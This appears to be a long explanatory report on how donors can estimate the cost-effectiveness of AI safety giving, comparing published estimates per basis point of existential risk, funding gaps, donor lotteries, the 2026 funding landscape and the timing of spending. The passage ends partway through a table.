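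The social event does so well because the model assumes that attendees will spend slightly more of their later careers on topics the centre considers relevant. The first version of the calculation gave the event 34,000 years per $1 million. Weighting people by seniority raised this to 77,000, and weighting their research by topic raised it to 394,000. The figure then fell to 29,000 after allowing for lower productivity at other ages, people leaving AI, and the lower value of later research.

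The Center for AI Safety based its estimates of shifts in research topic on practitioners' beliefs, and said this wasn't a robust way to estimate such an important input. It recommended comparing participants' research before and after the programme with that of a control group.

A donor can test these results by converting research years into basis points of existential risk. If hiring the scientist costs $27 million per basis point removed, the workshop costs $1.4 million per basis point and the social event $158,000. Thirty such social events would then lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in ten thousand. That is implausible, so either the assumed shifts are too large, or a research year gained this way reduces risk much less than one a donor pays for directly.

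Some people compare grants with each other instead of estimating each grant's absolute effect. The forum post *results of an informal survey on ai grantmaking* reports one such exercise. A commenter noted that even "exceptional technical researcher" covers people whose impact might differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Two people who give the same answer may therefore have very different researchers in mind. The commenter also said that one of the survey's prices, $100,000, was four or five times the actual cost of adding one place to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors.

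Comparing two options works better when the largest unknown affects both equally. Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, compared general alignment research with work on making aligned AI treat animals well. He thought that solving alignment might cost anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion. This thousandfold uncertainty cancels out because he assumed that the animal problem would cost a fixed fraction of the general one, between a thirtieth and a third. He estimated that a dollar buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem, with a 90% range from 0.22 to 5.1. The top of that range is only about 23 times the bottom, but the range is still too wide to settle which work is better, and the comparison can't be used to judge whether either is worth funding.

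### What safety research might have bought

Sempere's estimate for technical safety research starts with his guess that the whole AI safety community had lowered existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. The community had between 300 and 10,000 members, who had worked for an average of three to seven years at a cost of $70,000 to $150,000 a year each. Dividing the total cost by the reduction in risk gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point.

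The median cost of removing a basis point of risk is $26.7 million, but the mean is $93.8 billion, because the community achieved almost nothing in a few simulations and the cost in those was enormous. That mean is useless to a donor, who needs to know how much risk a gift removes on average. Suppose a basis point costs either $1 million or $1 billion, with equal probability. The mean cost is about $500 million. But a $1 million gift removes either one basis point or a thousandth of one, which averages about half a basis point, so the donor pays about $2 million per expected basis point.

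The expected effect of an extra dollar is the average number of basis points of risk it removes. In Sempere's model, $1 million removes 0.136 basis points on average, which works out to $7.4 million per basis point. This figure depends heavily on the chance that the community has already achieved a lot, so someone who finds that implausible should expect to pay more.

The estimate of $7.4 million per basis point is also an average over past work. If the next basis point costs six times the average, as in the logarithmic example, it costs about $44 million. Sempere thought that MATS was probably at least as cost-effective as the average because it selects and trains unusually talented people, which would offset some of this increase. SoGive's editors suspected that the community had lowered risk by more than he assumed, that it had fewer members, and that their careers were shorter, all of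 which would lower the cost per basis point. They also suspected that each person cost more, which would raise it.

Other estimates give the risk that one researcher removes, so a donor has to divide by what a researcher costs. In one example from the forum discussion *quant model for ai safety donations*, a researcher costs $1 million and lowers existential risk by one in a million, which works out to $100 million per basis point. The discussion cites costs from about $100,000 a year to $1.8 million for a MIRI researcher's whole career. Salaries are only part of the cost. MIRI, for example, planned to spend about half of its 2019 budget on research staff. At that ratio, a researcher paid $100,000 a year would cost about $200,000 a year.

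At that price, the 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years in Hazem's model cost $3 billion. If the risk of AI catastrophe is 25% and each doubling of researcher-years cuts that risk by 5%, the next doubling removes about 125 basis points. The next basis point then costs 0.69 × $3 billion / 125, or about $17 million.

Hazem was estimating the value of his own career, so he made two more adjustments. He estimated that a new graduate would be about 47% as productive as the average researcher during the 3.6 years he expected before human-level AI arrived. He also assumed that only 30% of the work would be additional, since someone equally good might otherwise take the job. The two adjustments raise the price sevenfold, to about $120 million. A donor who creates a new job may not need the 30% adjustment, but does have to consider whether another funder would have created the job.

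With the mistaken 0.75% risk that Hazem originally used, his inputs imply $3.9 billion per basis point. That is slightly worse value than malaria medicine for someone who counts only people now alive. Hazem still valued the career at $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, mainly because he counted 90 billion people, most of them not yet born. The forecaster who pointed out the mistake also found that Hazem had cited a January 2026 forecast of AI timelines that didn't exist. Hazem left the text unchanged, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions. The forecaster thought most of the remaining inputs looked about right.

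The other researcher estimate from April 2026, which valued a researcher's work in years of life, gives an even wider range. In its median case, 2,500 people work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by five percentage points. The expected reduction is 250 basis points for 12,500 years of work, or $10 million per basis point. In its cautious case, 10,000 people work for 20 years for a 1% chance of a reduction of one percentage point. The expected reduction is then one basis point for 200,000 years of work, which costs $40 billion.

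We can also use Dickens's estimate of the cost of solving alignment to work out the cost of reducing risk by another basis point. He put a 25% chance on the cost being between $1 billion and $32 billion, and a 75% chance on it being between $32 billion and $1 trillion. Each range covers five doublings. If we spread the probability evenly across the doublings within each range, each doubling of total spending raises the chance of success by five percentage points up to $32 billion, and by 15 points from there to $1 trillion.

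Dickens's model gives a 12% chance that total spending will be enough, which corresponds to spending of about $5.3 billion. At that level, raising the chance of success by one more basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs about $7.3 million. If failure leads to an existential catastrophe half the time, removing a basis point of existential risk costs about $15 million. Dickens gave every dollar an equal share of the credit, which produces a lower figure of $4.4 million per basis point of success. He noted that the relevant quantity is the chance that extra money turns failure into success, but said that modelling this directly had "made the math weird".

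On Dickens's numbers, returns can also improve as a field grows. Just below $32 billion, raising the chance of success by another basis point would cost about $44 million. Just above it, the same increase would cost $15 million, because he thinks the true cost is more likely to lie in the higher range. A donor who believed this would have a reason to help the field reach that size, even though most of the money spent before then would buy less success per dollar.

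### The price to accept and the price to find

Sempere thinks donors have mistaken the value of reducing existential risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) for a reasonable price to pay for it. For example, he estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him because they improved his work and mental health so much, but it would have been foolish to pay $6,000 when he could buy excellent ones for less than $500.

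If only people now alive count, $3.2 billion per basis point is the right break-even price for a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria medicine. It is far too high a limit for a donor who has already decided to work on existential risk. If technical research can remove a basis point of risk for $27 million, paying $500 million to remove one elsewhere wastes most of the money, even though it would still save more expected lives than spending the same amount on malaria medicine.

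People estimating what risk reduction is worth have given much higher prices. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. That is $25,000 for each expected life saved among people now alive, so spending at this price does more good per dollar than GiveWell's programmes only if future generations or other benefits count. A commenter on SoGive's post about thresholds said that Cotra was discussing research on faster responses to new diseases, and that Open Philanthropy had meant the bar to be conservative.

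Linch Zhang's well-known range of $100 million to $1 billion comes from a forum question about how many 2021 dollars people would trade for a one-basis-point (0.01 percentage point) reduction in existential risk. Zhang based the range on a gut feeling about the grants then available. In September 2022 Zhang added that the figures were off the cuff and not robust, that there were more reasons to raise them than to lower them, and that they shouldn't guide large decisions.

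SoGive collected other answers. Zach Stein-Perlman's started at $25 million, and he said he would be sad to trade $100 million for one basis point, because the money could do more if funders granted it reasonably well. William Kiely gave about $100 million, with a range of $34 million to $340 million, and Simon Skade gave $154 million. Sempere's own early answers ran from $99 billion into the trillions because he was estimating what survival was worth. SoGive suggested $100 million to $5.17 billion as a reasonable range. The agreement among the lower answers is weak evidence, because people gave them in the same discussions and could see one another's numbers.

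Sempere later worked out two limits on what a donor should pay. For the lower one, he assumed that donors had between $3 billion and $15 billion to spend on existential risk, and that the risk was between 7% and 30%. If spending all the money removed all the risk, the cost would average about $5.4 million per basis point.

The average of $5.4 million per basis point is a minimum because donors can't remove more than the whole risk. In practice they will remove less, so they will pay more on average, and if returns diminish, the last basis point will cost more than that average. They should therefore be eager to pay $5.4 million for any basis point. The minimum rises with the money available. With $50 billion and an 18% risk, it would be about $28 million.

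To set an upper limit on the cost of reducing risk, Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could plausibly make against a threat such as AI. Between 10 million and 100 million people would work for 5 to 50 years, each paid $20,000 to $200,000 a year, and would reduce the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost is about $3 billion per basis point. He would reject any project that costs more per basis point, because at that rate even a worldwide effort couldn't eliminate the risk.

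Sempere accepted that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't logically apply to a small donor, who may care much more about the future. The rule also treats every basis point as costing the same, although the last few might cost far more than the first. The rule is still useful for a donor who counts only people alive now, because the limit happens to be close to the price at which reducing existential risk does as much good per dollar as malaria medicine.

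### All the estimates in one unit

The table separates estimates of what a basis point of risk reduction costs from amounts people suggested paying for it. Conversions from researchers' time to dollars use $200,000 per year of work, except in the one-in-a-million example, which has its own cost figure.

| Estimate | Kind | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS workshop, if hiring a scientist costs $27 million per basis point | Cost | $1.4 million |
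| One point per doubling, at $500 million a year | Cost (invented example) | $3.5 million |
| April 2026 researcher estimate, median case | Cost | $10 million |
| Dickens, if half of failures are catastrophic | Cost | $15 million |
| Hazem, average researcher, 25% risk | Cost | $17 million |
| Sempere, technical research | Cost | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion (median $27 million) |
| One-in-a-million researcher who costs $1 million | Cost (example) | $100 million |
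| Hazem, new graduate, 25% risk | Cost | $120 million |
| Hazem, new graduate, mistaken 0.75% risk | Cost | $3.9 billion |
| April 2026 researcher estimate, cautious case | Cost | $40 billion |
| Sempere, ambitious price | Price to accept | $5.4 million |
| Zhang | Price to accept | $100 million to $1 billion |
| SoGive, suggested range | Price to accept | $100 million to $5.17 billion |
| Sempere, ceiling | Price to accept | $3 billion |
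| Break-even with malaria medicine | Price to accept | $3.2 billion |
| Cotra | Price to accept | $20 billion |

Salamon's 2009 figure of $88,000 is lower than any of these. Several of the central cost estimates fall between $10 million and $120 million, which would make AI safety research 27 to 320 times as cost-effective as malaria medicine at saving people now alive. But most of these estimates come from people who already took the risk seriously, and they rest on the assumption that the field's work reduces it.

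Most of the spread in the price comes from uncertainty about how much risk the field removes. In Sempere's model, the highest guess for this amount is 200 times the lowest. The same ratio is 33 for the size of the community, and little more than two each for pay and career length. If the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, the amount of risk removed accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the price. Pay and career length together account for about 3%.

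The two cases in the April 2026 researcher estimate differ in a similar way. Their prices differ by a factor of 4,000, with a factor of 250 coming from the expected cut in risk and a factor of 16 from the years of work. Charities could easily report salaries and career lengths, but this would barely narrow the range. A donor would learn much more from evidence that a particular safety technique had stopped dangerous behaviour in a powerful AI, and that the AI's developers would not have found another way to stop it.

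## Whether a small organisation's next dollar makes a difference

Even when a field badly needs money, a gift to one of its organisations can achieve nothing. The organisation may have no plans for the money, or another donor may have been about to give the same amount.

In February 2011, Karnofsky asked the Singularity Institute's staff about its finances. They said it spent about $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Michael Vassar, the president, $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

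Karnofsky then asked whether substantially more money would lead to more work. The staff had no immediate plans for the extra money. They liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire, and they were thinking about better living and working space. Building a safe AI might later cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team. The institute therefore had little room for more funding in 2011, though it expected to have much more room later.

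Salamon had sounded keener about a year earlier, when a reader asked her what the institute would do with another $1,000. She said the institute was "strongly money-limited" and that $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of work by someone like the previous summer's fellows. That person could help finish papers that the staff had long had ideas for but no time to write. The 2009 summer programme had cost about $30,000 for 15 people, who stayed for varying lengths of time. At least three had gone on to do useful research, and at least three others planned to become long-term donors.

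If the programme was the reason those three became researchers, it recruited them for $10,000 each. But people who spend a summer at an AI-risk charity are already interested in AI risk, so some of them might have become researchers anyway.

The two accounts are compatible. The institute could use small sums to pay for junior help, but it had no plan for a large sum. However, because its income at least covered its spending, part of a gift made in early 2011 might have stayed in the bank.

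Salamon also suggested the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Carl Shulman said in 2011 that it would hire more researchers if it had the money, at about $200,000 for a two-year position. He warned donors not to expect another Nick Bostrom, because academics rarely give up their own research plans for someone else's, and said they should judge by the average of its last several hires. Some of those hires had done almost nothing on existential risk, although the institute's conferences also drew in outside researchers.

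If a typical hire there spent a quarter of their time on existential risk, a year of relevant work cost $400,000. At Salamon's price, the same money would have paid for about 33 years of work by summer fellows. The fellows weren't necessarily a better buy, because they needed supervision from staff who Salamon said were already fully booked.

### Spending in lumps

A $1,000 gift can have the same expected value whether a charity can spend every dollar separately or has to save until it can hire a whole researcher. Suppose each hire costs $100,000 and the charity makes one whenever its savings reach that amount. If the donor has no idea how much it has saved, every amount below $100,000 is equally likely. The gift completes a hire only if the charity is within $1,000 of its target, so the chance of that is 1%. A 1% chance of $100,000 worth of work is worth $1,000 in expectation.

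The other 99% of the time, the gift brings the next hire forward, by about two days if donations arrive at $200,000 a year.

The calculation changes when the donor knows more. If the charity needs another $60,000 by Friday to keep a candidate and has no other funding in prospect, $1,000 will almost certainly not save the hire. If it needs only $1,000, the gift secures the hire, but other donors can see the gap too, and one of them would probably have filled it. The charity also needs a suitable candidate. If it has a 30% chance of finding one once it has the money, the chance that the gift soon leads to a hire falls from 1% to 0.3%.

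### When somebody else would have paid

In GiveWell's malaria example, crowding out left the gift with about 77% of its value. A donor can make the same kind of adjustment for an AI-risk charity. Let *q* be the chance that a large funder would have filled the gap. If the gift saves that funder the money, let *r* be the good it does elsewhere, as a fraction of the good it would have done at this charity. Then

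share of the value kept = (1 − *q*) + *q* × *r*

If *q* is 80% and *r* is 0.5, the gift keeps 20% + 40%, or 60%, of its value.

| Chance that a large funder would have paid (*q*) | Freed money does no good (*r* = 0) | Half as much good (*r* = 0.5) | Nearly as much good (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

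Nuño Sempere's median estimate for technical safety research was $27 million per basis point. If crowding out leaves the gift with 60% of its value, the cost rises to $45 million. Malaria medicine would cost $3.2 billion to save as many people now alive as a one-basis-point reduction in risk would, so crowding out would have to destroy more than 99% of the gift's value to make the two equally cost-effective. That could happen only if a large funder was almost certain to pay and had almost no other good use for the money. Crowding out is therefore unlikely to change the choice between AI safety and malaria medicine, but it can easily change the choice between two AI-safety organisations.

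### Do small donors still matter?

By 2021, donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, disagreed with some small donors who concluded that their money no longer mattered.

Todd's example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million. If someone gives the centre another $1,000, either its budget grows by $1,000 or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less next time and spends the money on another long-term risk. Either way, he argued, the gift does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's own last $1,000. His argument implies that *r* is close to 1 in the formula.

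He also thought that small donors could sometimes do better than a foundation. They may know a talented person whom no foundation has met, or a project too small to be worth a grantmaker's time. Some political campaigns can't accept more than $5,000 from any one donor. Organisations are also safer with several sources of money than with one.

In a "red team" post, a deliberate attempt to find weaknesses in Todd's case, a blogger replied that the value of freed money depends on how the foundation works. A foundation that spends a fixed amount each year will give the money to its next choice, but one that funds everything above a certain standard will keep it. The blogger thought it most likely that Open Philanthropy funded every excellent project its staff had time to examine. Saving it $1,000 on a charity it already knew would give the staff no extra time, so the money would go unspent and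 the donor would in effect have given it to Dustin Moskovitz. Todd himself had estimated that the movement was giving away only about 1% of its money each year.

Todd replied that large donors intend to spend nearly all their money eventually, so a dollar saved today pays for a grant later. In his simplified example, the first $1 billion spent on long-term risks produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100 and the next $100 billion produces 10. Donors who have $10 billion will average 190 units per dollar. If small donors add $1 million, their money produces 100 units per dollar, which is below the average but the same as the large donors' own last million. If another billionaire instead adds $10 billion, most of that money falls into the next range, so it averages only 19 units per dollar.

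Later events gave each side some support. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Money it saved in 2021 therefore had a good chance of being useful within five years. But some of the $50 billion never arrived, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had planned to give away billions, collapsed in 2022. Todd had suggested that small donors could keep savings in case the large donors disappeared.

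Todd's argument also holds only if the freed money stays within the same cause. About half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026 is going to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, according to The Next Web (2026). If a dollar saved on AI safety paid for malaria medicine instead, *r* would be less than 0.01 on Sempere's estimate.

A donor can't necessarily find out *q* by asking. GiveWell illustrated this problem with an example of two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob will pay, she'll give nothing. Bob would rather share the cost, so he has a reason to hide his plans. Large foundations are in Bob's position, and according to the red-team post, they might have altruistic reasons to be less than open with small donors.

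Open Philanthropy published a rule that it would usually provide no more than half of an organisation's funding. If only that limit prevents a larger grant, a small donor's $1,000 lets the foundation give another $1,000. If the organisation would have reached its full budget anyway, the gift only replaces money from another donor.

### Asking what each extra dollar is worth

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, builds diminishing returns into its decisions. It recruits temporary evaluators, called recommenders, who state how valuable the next dollar to each applicant would be, given what that applicant has already received. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, assigning some money on behalf of each one to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The recommenders discuss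 the results and revise their numbers. The funders also decide how much to defer to each recommender.

Suppose there are two recommenders, Ann and Ben, and $400,000 to divide in steps of $100,000. The invented scores below are for an applicant's first and second $100,000.

| Applicant | Ann's scores | Ben's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, then 6 | 1, then 1 | 5.5, then 3.5 |
| Y | 5, then 4 | 3, then 2 | 4, then 3 |
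| Z | 0, then 0 | 9, then 6 | 4.5, then 3 |

Ann gives $100,000 to X, Ben gives $100,000 to Z, and both repeat their choice on their second turn, so X and Z each receive $200,000 and Y gets nothing. If they had used the average scores, X would still have received $200,000, but Y and Z would have received $100,000 each. The fund deliberately favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody quite likes. It has since added a simulated recommender that uses the average scores. This recommender accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

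An applicant's result can therefore depend on a few people. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, with 97% of it recommended by a group of three. The main group of six recommended only $46,000, but that may not reflect a low opinion of MIRI, because two of the six were its leaders and the fund's rules in an earlier round barred recommenders from funding groups in which they had a conflict of interest.

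All but $215,000 of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other people gave. The fund introduced these pledges in 2025, partly to make organisations less dependent on him. If each dollar from a small donor brings in *m* matching dollars that would otherwise have done *r* times as much good elsewhere, that dollar is worth 1 + *m* × (1 − *r*) unmatched dollars. With a one-to-one match and *r* at 0.5, it is worth 1.5. The match adds nothing if Tallinn's money would have done just as much good elsewhere, or if other donors would have given enough to secure the whole pledge anyway.

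Small donors can also use the fund's scores to find applicants that still have room for more funding. After the 2025 round, the fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what its recommenders would have funded with more money than Tallinn provided. But the scores are opinions, and an applicant may have found other money since the recommenders gave them.

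### Donor lotteries

Someone with $1,000 to give can't sensibly spend weeks comparing organisations. Suppose good research takes 100 hours, the donor values each hour at $30, and the research makes a gift 20% more effective. The donor would spend $3,000 worth of time to make a $1,000 gift do as much good as a $1,200 one.

In a donor lottery, the donor swaps the $1,000 for a 1% chance to decide where $100,000 goes. The expected donation is the same, but only the winner has to do the research, so its expected cost falls to $30. The expected benefit of the research is still $200, a 1% chance of gaining 20% of $100,000. A winner can also pay for a whole hire or ask for new proposals.

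Shulman and Paul Christiano organised the first donor lottery for effective altruists in January 2017. Eighteen people put in $45,650, and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had contributed $5,050, won. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, later ran 16 lotteries worth $4.7 million in total. In the last draw, in January 2025, an anonymous donor won the right to direct $200,000, according to a comment on *The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (2024). The group then stopped running lotteries to focus on its pledge, as it announced in *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025), and looked for another organisation to run them.

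A donor lottery is a poor choice for someone who supplies a large part of a charity's tiny budget. A charity that spends $50,000 a year would much rather have a certain $10,000 than a 10% chance of $100,000. Lotteries are also hard to explain. *Mildly Against Donor Lotteries* gives the example of telling a friend that you swapped $10,000 for a 1% chance of donating $1 million and lost. The friend might think you gambled away a year's donations.

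### Who pays for AI safety in late 2026

The most complete public list of AI safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to fund. Many of the list's numbers are best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
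| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
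| BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | $7 million | $33 million |

The known amounts add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic and the table covers most of the field, the next basis point costs about three times as much as a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's share fell from 72% to 54%, so organisations have somewhat more choice of funders. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is among the least certain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had published no list of them by 1 November.

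Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The Resolution grant is 320 times the Singularity Institute's 2011 budget.

Much more money may be coming from people who own shares in AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the two sales would create $370 billion in charitable assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion, roughly 20 times what all the funders in the table expect to spend on AI safety. Nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety. Alexander Berger,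 who runs Coefficient Giving, said he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because the donors are separate individuals.

Little of this money had arrived by the summer. A mid-2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been giving for a long time. Growing public concern about AI hadn't yet brought in much money from new donors.

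Several of the larger funders have little use for a $1,000 gift. Coefficient Giving seeks partners who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's private funds are for people giving over $100,000. Lightcone Commons, a new group that uses a method similar to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, asks donors to consider giving at least $50,000 in a round. In 2021 Todd recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, but it gave out only $1.2 million in 2025, down from $5–6 million a year earlier, and closed in August 2026. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, is asking for donations but had not published any of its grants by November. Small donors can also give directly to an organisation or choose a project on Manifund.

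### Are people scarcer than money?

Coefficient Giving said in September that the field had more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main limit was staff time. One of its grantmakers made the same case in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and without that person the money would usually go unspent for another year.

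Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could use an extra $10 million well, including METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the training programme MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders distribute millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if it was easy and useful.

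The grantmaker gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money, and they have very different implications for a small donor:

- The organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Then *q* is low, and an outside gift keeps nearly all its value.
- It may have uses for the money that are good but fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. Nobody is crowded out, but each dollar does less.
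- Its need may be recent, or its application may be in a queue. Coefficient Giving will probably pay in the end, so the gift mainly lets the work start a few months earlier.

The shortage of grantmakers also supports the red-team argument. If staff time limits Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, saving it $1,000 on an organisation it already supports won't produce another grant this year. If *q* is 90% for such an organisation and *r* is only 0.1, the gift keeps 19% of its value, and Sempere's estimate rises from $27 million to $142 million per basis point. For a group that needs independent money, with *q* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the gift keeps 95% of its value and the cost is about $28 million per basis point.

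Money can attract people, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged the groups it funds to offer higher salaries. But some of the people these groups hire already work on AI safety. If half of an organisation's new researchers leave similar jobs that nobody else can fill, the field gains only half as many researchers as the organisation does. Funders also compete for staff. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November.

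Small projects still run out of money. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. If the other 58 needed the same average amount, about $30,000 each, funding them would have cost less than $1.8 million, or about a thousandth of the field's expected spending this year. Some of the 58 may have been weaker than the funded projects or found money elsewhere.

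Some kinds of work are hard for institutions to fund. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they closed it partly because of friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended, because it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Several other large funders, including Astralis and the OpenAI Foundation, don't take unsolicited applications for AI safety work, so an unknown group has to wait for them to find it.

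An organisation may also have a funding gap because funders know something bad about it. Coefficient Giving's grantmaker said that private information counted against some of the groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported. Small donors rarely see such information. Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, replied to Trazzi that large funders gain little by publishing their assessments and that opinions in this small field travel mostly by word of mouth. If a third of the projects that every funder has turned down would each do as much harm as each of the others would do good, a gift to a random one is worth a third of what it appears to be. A donor who has worked with the applicant may be able to avoid the bad ones, which is why both Todd and his critic suggested funding people you know.

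## Whether to give now or later

A donor can spend $1,000 this year, or invest it and give more later. Let *r* be the investment's return over a year, *g* the rise in the price per basis point, and *h* the chance that the money loses its use during the year, for example because superintelligence arrives. Waiting a year buys more risk reduction if

(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*) > 1 + *g*

Suppose the return is 7%, *h* is 5% and the price of risk reduction rises by 21%, as it would with logarithmic returns in a field growing at that rate. A donor who waits then gets 1.07 × 0.95 / 1.21, or 84%, of the risk reduction available today. The main argument for waiting is that the price could fall instead, perhaps because AI makes safety research cheaper.

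When advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves affect this choice in different ways. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2029 and then a ten-year takeoff could hold some money back until people know what the systems are like. Someone who expects it in 2045, with superintelligence a month later, can invest for almost twenty years but has to spend nearly everything before the takeoff starts.

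### Preparing for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that scenarios in which AI arrives early deserve more work than their probability alone suggests. If AI arrives in ten years, nothing people do after that can help, so the field will have done less work than if AI takes fifty years. With diminishing returns, an extra dollar does more good in the early scenario.

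Here is an invented example in which each doubling of total spending removes 100 basis points of risk in either scenario.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Total safety spending before it arrives | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Price per basis point if this scenario occurs | $35 million | $693 million |
| Price per expected basis point | $173 million | $866 million |

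The scenario in which AI arrives early is a quarter as likely as the one in which it arrives late, but it gets a twentieth as much money, so a dollar aimed at it does five times as much good as a dollar aimed at the late scenario. Money invested now to give later helps only if AI arrives late. If research paid for today is useful in both scenarios, a donor who invests instead has to turn each dollar into six to do as much good. At a 7% annual return, that takes about 26 years.

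Cotton-Barratt counted arrival within 20 years as "soon" and arrival 20 to 70 years away as "later". He compared the two with this formula:

value of work on soon / value of work on later = (*p*ₛ / *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ / *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ / *r*ₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will do on it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, and their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying these medians gives 3.3 in favour of the soon scenario.

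That formula assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger until AI arrives. The result then depends only on the ratio of probabilities and the ratio of work already done, which had a median of 3. The result is 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

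The estimates varied too much to settle the matter. Answers for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest answers to all three questions gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt had another reason to suspect that people were neglecting early arrival. Anyone who spends a career preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the work was worth doing.

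### How fast to spend a fund

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. The funder has three stocks: money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence over the people who develop AI (*I*). If *x* and *y* are annual spending on research and influence, Cook's best guesses give these yearly changes:

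change in *M* = investment return − *x* − *y*

change in *R* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03 × *R*

change in *I* = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25 × *I*

The exponent of 0.3 means doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Spending $100 million a year for ten years therefore produces about five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year, ignoring the small share that goes out of date. This is a strong reason not to leave all the spending until the last moment. Influence fades much faster than research, losing half its value in less than three years. The factor *c* also falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers.

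Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is. As preparedness increases, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising fastest in the middle. The best schedule gives the highest average chance of success over all the dates when AI might arrive, with a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes and anything else that could make the work useless.

The table gives the approximate share of the fund to spend each year between 2022 and 2030. In the easy, medium and hard cases, the chance of success if human-level AI had arrived in 2022 would have been 25%, 10% and 4% respectively.

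| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
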